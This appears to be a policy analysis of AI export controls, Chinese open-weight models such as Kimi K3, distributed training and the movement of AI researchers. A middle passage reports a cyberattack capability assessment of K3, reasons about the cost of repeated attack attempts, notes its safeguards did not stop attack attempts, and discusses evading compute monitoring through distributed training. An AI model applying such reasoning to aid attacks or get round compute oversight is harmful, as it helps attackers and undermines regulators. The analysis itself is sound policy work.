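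Customers also clearly choose open models because they can customise them. Thomson Reuters had used Claude to review documents, then adapted Alibaba's open Qwen model for the job. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, trained Kimi K3 further on legal work and reported that the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on complex legal tasks. For a customer with one specialised job, an open model can work better than the closed one it replaces.

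There is less evidence that fear of a cut-off pushes firms to substitutes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours tighter chip controls, claims in its policy brief *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) that the American government's reversals have driven more American firms to Chinese models, but it gives no figures. In one count, Chinese open-weight models already had more than half of OpenRouter traffic by April 2026, two months before the order, so fear of another order cannot explain their rise to that point.

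Broader distrust of suppliers predates the June order by more than a year. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied posts up to January 2025 on an online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members wanted privacy, control and protection from unstable platforms, but complained that open models were hard to set up and often performed worse. These members were enthusiasts, who may not think like corporate buyers.

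A researcher could isolate the effect of the June order by comparing companies outside the United States with similar American ones. Both can save money with DeepSeek, but only the foreign companies have to worry about an order aimed at foreigners. If fear of being denied access matters, the foreign companies should have moved further towards open models since June than the American ones. OpenRouter might have the records for such a test, but no one seems to have published one.

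Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish their weights. A laboratory that is short of chips can let foreign companies run its model on their own chips. In August Moonshot was discussing such an arrangement for K3 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue. But publishing weights is also good advertising, and Meta did it for years even though the controls did not limit how many chips it could buy.

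### How close Kimi K3 came

K3 is the best-documented test of how close an open-weight model can get to closed ones. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs $15 per million output tokens, more than three times as much as GLM-5.2. Moonshot itself admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

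A week after the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint assessment of K3's skill at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
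| Browser vulnerabilities, out of 41, exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 | 20 on average |

With only one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps is a steadier measure, and it also puts K3 well behind. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that by March 2026 the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company. K3 got about as far in July. If the two simulations were similar, K3 was roughly half a year behind the best models, close to the long-run average gap of seven months.

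The gap may matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. At a success rate of 10 percent, 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time needs only three. The British centre estimated that a full attempt with an early-2026 model costs about £65, so the 19 extra attempts would cost little more than £1,200. On a real network, though, each failure might alert the defenders. Repetition also helps much less with the browser vulnerabilities, where K3 did not succeed once.

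The assessors had also switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone planning a crime, K3 may therefore be a closer substitute than the scores indicate, and sometimes the more useful tool.

Harvey's legal results a month later put a customised K3 ahead of Fable, but on a much narrower set of tasks. Both comparisons are now dated because most leading developers had released newer models by November.

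K3's weights are far easier to use than to reproduce. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100 chips. Chip controls can limit how many customers a Chinese company serves with such a model, but an army or criminal group that needs to run only one copy could probably get 18 chips.

### Training across many sites

Training a new frontier model still takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development later. He worries, among other things, about distributed training, in which many small sites train one model together over the internet.

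Communication is the main obstacle to training a model across several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different examples and combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means exchanging about 200 gigabytes, which takes 4 seconds over a data-centre connection of 400 gigabits per second but 27 minutes over a one-gigabit internet line. If each site instead trains alone for 500 steps before sharing its results, the delay averages about 3 seconds per step. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

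Public examples of training a model across distant sites have been small. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread across three continents, while K3 has 280 times as many. The largest such projects are probably much bigger two years later, but Barnett gives no figures for them. Barnett also says that a relatively small number of large data centres still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

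Distributed training could make scattered chips more useful, including smuggled ones in groups of a few hundred, but it would not give China any more chips, so it could not cancel the export controls by itself. It could also weaken the November rule on rented computing power. Fourteen rentals, each just below the limit of about 760 H100s, would together reach the bottom of Barnett's range for frontier training. American regulators already add together data centres that operate as one system, but they would have to find out that separate customers in separate countries were working on the same model.

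Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of any cluster that governments do not monitor. This would help because every site in the simplest form of distributed training has to hold a complete copy of the model. Governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but this would affect many more businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though Barnett notes that skilled operators might be able to hide it.

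Better algorithms may be a bigger problem for such limits. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years, and a developer might not need to spread the work over many sites.

### Possible limits on Chinese models

Foreign users of Chinese models could also lose access to new ones. China's Commerce Ministry talked with Chinese AI companies in July about export controls on both closed and open models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. It also considered heavier criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD. The talks had not stopped Moonshot from offering K3 to foreign developers, since Harvey had built a product on it by late August.

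After K3's release, the White House began to consider a domestic ban on business use of Chinese models, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). Such a ban would protect American developers from cheaper competitors at home, but customers in other countries could still use Chinese models.

Models that people had already downloaded would still work but slowly fall behind, and the other open-weight developers might not produce replacements quickly. The most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026, according to Hugging Face. As of August, the American alternatives from Meta and Thinking Machines had generally not matched K3's scale.

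## People and know-how that cross borders

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but they will not learn from the file how to build a better model. Some of that know-how is in published papers, which no government can take back. Much of the rest is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was public, but he found no laboratory that had got one working from written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who had already built one. TSMC had similar trouble with its own factory in Arizona. It had the designs, machines and money, but in 2023 it postponed production by about a year, blamed a shortage of skilled workers and sent technicians from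 Taiwan.

Other knowledge is secret but easy to pass on. A researcher can share a list of failed training experiments in a phone call, and it could save a rival laboratory months. A ban on hiring does little to protect such secrets, though it better protects tacit skill, which a rival can get only by employing the person for a while. AI laboratories probably depend more on secrets than chip factories do, since a rival with enough computers can test a training method within days.

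### Sharing technology with foreigners at home

The American "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*, and it exempts research that scientists would ordinarily publish. Under BIS guidance for biology and chemistry laboratories, the technology is treated as exported to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

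The rule screens for risk only roughly. A Chinese engineer in California may need a licence to see a chip design while she is on a work visa, but not once she has a green card, even though she could still move back to Shanghai. When green cards take longer to process, the rule therefore covers more people, whether or not anyone intends it.

The June order on Anthropic's models applied the same idea to a product with very many users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the order could also cover indirect use. If a bank's internal software sent requests to Fable, the bank would have to know the nationality of every employee and contractor who used that software.

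Such a rule is also awkward for the laboratories. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that people from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, and Americans 37 percent. Many of the Chinese researchers presumably now have green cards or American passports, but a strict rule on model know-how could still keep a large part of a laboratory's staff from doing their own work.

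The 2022 ban on Americans helping to make advanced chips in China affected Americans already working at Chinese chip companies. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 of these companies that October. Some left their jobs, but Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, gave up his American citizenship instead.

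### What Qian Xuesen took to China

People who warn against restricting scientists usually cite Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and applied for American citizenship in 1949. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a communist, and he lost his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. They ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five more years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, during talks in which China freed captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official, called the episode "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

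Losing his clearance probably drove Qian out, since he had been planning to become an American. But the five years of confinement delayed his arrival in China. China set up its missile programme in 1956 with Qian in a leading role, so it might have started earlier if he had arrived in 1950. However, the country was then fighting in Korea and had very little industry to build missiles with.

Popular accounts call Qian Xuesen the father of Chinese rocketry. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), gives him more credit as an organiser and teacher than as a designer of particular missiles. China's first missile, built in 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and Soviet engineers had supplied the drawings and much of the training. Four other engineers, Ren Xinmin, Tu Shou'e, Huang Weilu and Liang Shoupan, led much of the design work on later missiles. All four had studied in the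 United States or Britain and had gone home by 1949 without being deported.

China would therefore probably have built long-range missiles without Qian, though perhaps some years later. His case is good evidence that a government can drive away someone who wanted to stay, but weaker evidence that doing so changed the balance between the two countries.

### Chip engineers from Taiwan

Liang Mong-song may be the closest equivalent in the chip industry. He left a senior research job at TSMC in 2009 and later worked for Samsung. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was mass-producing the generation of chips that TSMC had feared he would help it make. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, hired him as co-chief executive in 2017. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was making denser 7-nanometre chips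 by 2022, without EUV machines.

Hiring experienced engineers was not always enough. Nikkei Asia reported in 2020 that two Chinese start-ups had recruited more than 100 TSMC engineers. One of the start-ups, HSMC in Wuhan, had also hired a former head of research at TSMC, but it ran out of money before it made any commercial chips. SMIC already had working factories, experienced staff and patient state investors, so a few experts could make much more difference there.

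Both cases began before the AI chip controls, so the controls did not start the recruitment. They may well have increased it, because a company that cannot buy the best machines needs people who can get more out of older ones. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* reports salary offers of five to ten times the average, and 166 investigations opened by Taiwan since 2020, with at least 36 convictions. In the summer of 2026 investigators searched 64 sites and questioned 114 people about 17 companies that allegedly hid their Chinese backers, according to BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026). These figures measure police work. Testing the controls' effect would require a yearly count of engineers who moved, which nobody has published.

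Taiwan is also prosecuting people for trade secret theft. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that a former executive was charged in July. Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, reports that four former employees were charged. In 2025, prosecutors brought a similar case over TSMC secrets that allegedly went to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. Japan could buy advanced chips freely, so a shortage due to export controls cannot have been the motive in that case.

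### Fewer researchers moving to the United States

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, the most of any country outside China and more than four times as many as in India, which comes next. But the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the report.

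The report itself gives only net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. Suppose 400 researchers arrive in a month and 270 leave, a net gain of 130. If departures rise to 374, the net gain falls by 80 percent to 26, although just as many people are arriving. The published figures are 12-month averages, apparently of people per month:

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow per month, 2025 |
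|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |

The American gain peaked at 324.6 people a month in 2022 and was down to 26 a month in 2025. That came to about 310 people for the year, or 0.14 percent of the number already in the country. The United States has lost most of this source of growth, but its existing researchers are not leaving in large numbers.

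Export controls are an unlikely explanation, because they do not stop an Indian or Canadian researcher from taking most American jobs. The data cover only talent outside China, so they are weak evidence about moves between China and the United States.

Visa policy could explain more, at least for 2025. The Trump administration paused new student visa interviews for several weeks that spring, and in September it introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. But if the 80 percent refers to net flow, the monthly gain had already dropped to about 130 by 2024, so roughly two-thirds of the fall from the 2022 peak came before those measures. The peak may have included people delayed by the pandemic, and American technology companies began large layoffs late in 2022.

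Better offers elsewhere are probably not the main cause, because none of the 20 other countries in the data gained more than about five people a month. India seems once to have had a net loss of hundreds of people a month, so many who would have left for the United States may now be staying home. ThePrint, an Indian news site, quotes the report as saying that India is turning from an exporter of talent into an absorber. Some of the change may also reflect a delay in the data, which track people through the papers and models they produce. Someone who moved in late 2025 might not appear at the new location for months.

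BCG (2026), a consultancy, found that international migration by PhD holders across all fields fell 19 percent in a year and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. Visa policy probably worsened the American decline, but something else seems to have started it.

### China's limits on people and company sales

The Chinese government has gone much further than the American one in trying to keep its own experts at home. The best-known case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that China barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April, China prohibited the sale and told the parties to withdraw, although Manus's website already described the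 company as part of Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

By September Manus was independent again under its founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)). The government had undone the sale, but Meta's engineers kept any know-how they had gained from Manus's staff in the meantime.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a fuller version of the same story, adds that officials choose people for their individual importance rather than their rank. The anonymous sources did not know how many people the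 rule covered. By late September, the government had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, according to another Bloomberg report cited in 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026).

New Chinese regulations support these limits. One on outbound investment, in force since July, treats sending technical staff abroad or training people there as a possible transfer of restricted technology, according to CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*. It resembles the American deemed-export rule but concerns China's own experts working abroad. Another, in force since 15 September, lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also reports the government's assurance that ordinary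 travellers have nothing to fear.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and detailed papers on its methods, yet its researchers need permission to travel. Officials may think the researchers know a good deal that the papers leave out. Or they may mostly fear losing the researchers' future work, or want closer control of private companies.

American policy may have given China more reason to impose these exit limits. Controls on chips and models give Chinese founders a good reason to move to Singapore, where both are easier to get. If enough founders had left, the controls would have further weakened China's AI industry. The exit limits partly prevent that, though China restricted travel by nuclear scientists and state executives long before AI was a concern.

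### Whether restrictions keep a lead

Supporters of restrictions can point to Liang, and to Abdul Qadeer Khan, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. One person sometimes takes years of work with them, so a government might accept losing a lot of ordinary talent to stop one such move. But it would have to know whom to stop, and neither TSMC nor Khan's Dutch employer knew in time.

A broad ban on Chinese AI researchers looks very harmful to the United States because most of those who come stay. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Barring all 100 would have prevented at most 13 from taking their experience home, and the United States would have lost the other 87. Some of them would presumably have worked in China instead.

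China can also train its own AI researchers. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution looked up the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. American visa and hiring rules could not have stopped those people from learning what they knew, except by slowing what reached them through papers and colleagues.

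There is fairly good evidence that suspicion drives scientists away. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for hiding Chinese ties. Yu Xie and colleagues found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after it began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better Chinese salaries could account for part of the increase. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes a case in which suspicion and money both played a part. Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher, left Los Angeles in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing after his work had become marginal in America and his background had drawn suspicion.

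The same essay is wrong to say that no prominent researcher has publicly moved from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. The essay's proposals are milder than a ban: better funding, few barriers to movement, and conditions such as a cooling-off period for people whose training the public has paid for.

A short cooling-off period might work unusually well in AI. If Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, a competitor will have already worked out many of the secrets known to a researcher who has to wait a year before joining it. Tacit skill would stay useful for longer. The researcher would still be free to move after the wait. Google DeepMind has reportedly used noncompete clauses of up to a year in Britain. Most of the leading American laboratories are in California, where state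 law makes such clauses unenforceable for nearly all employees.
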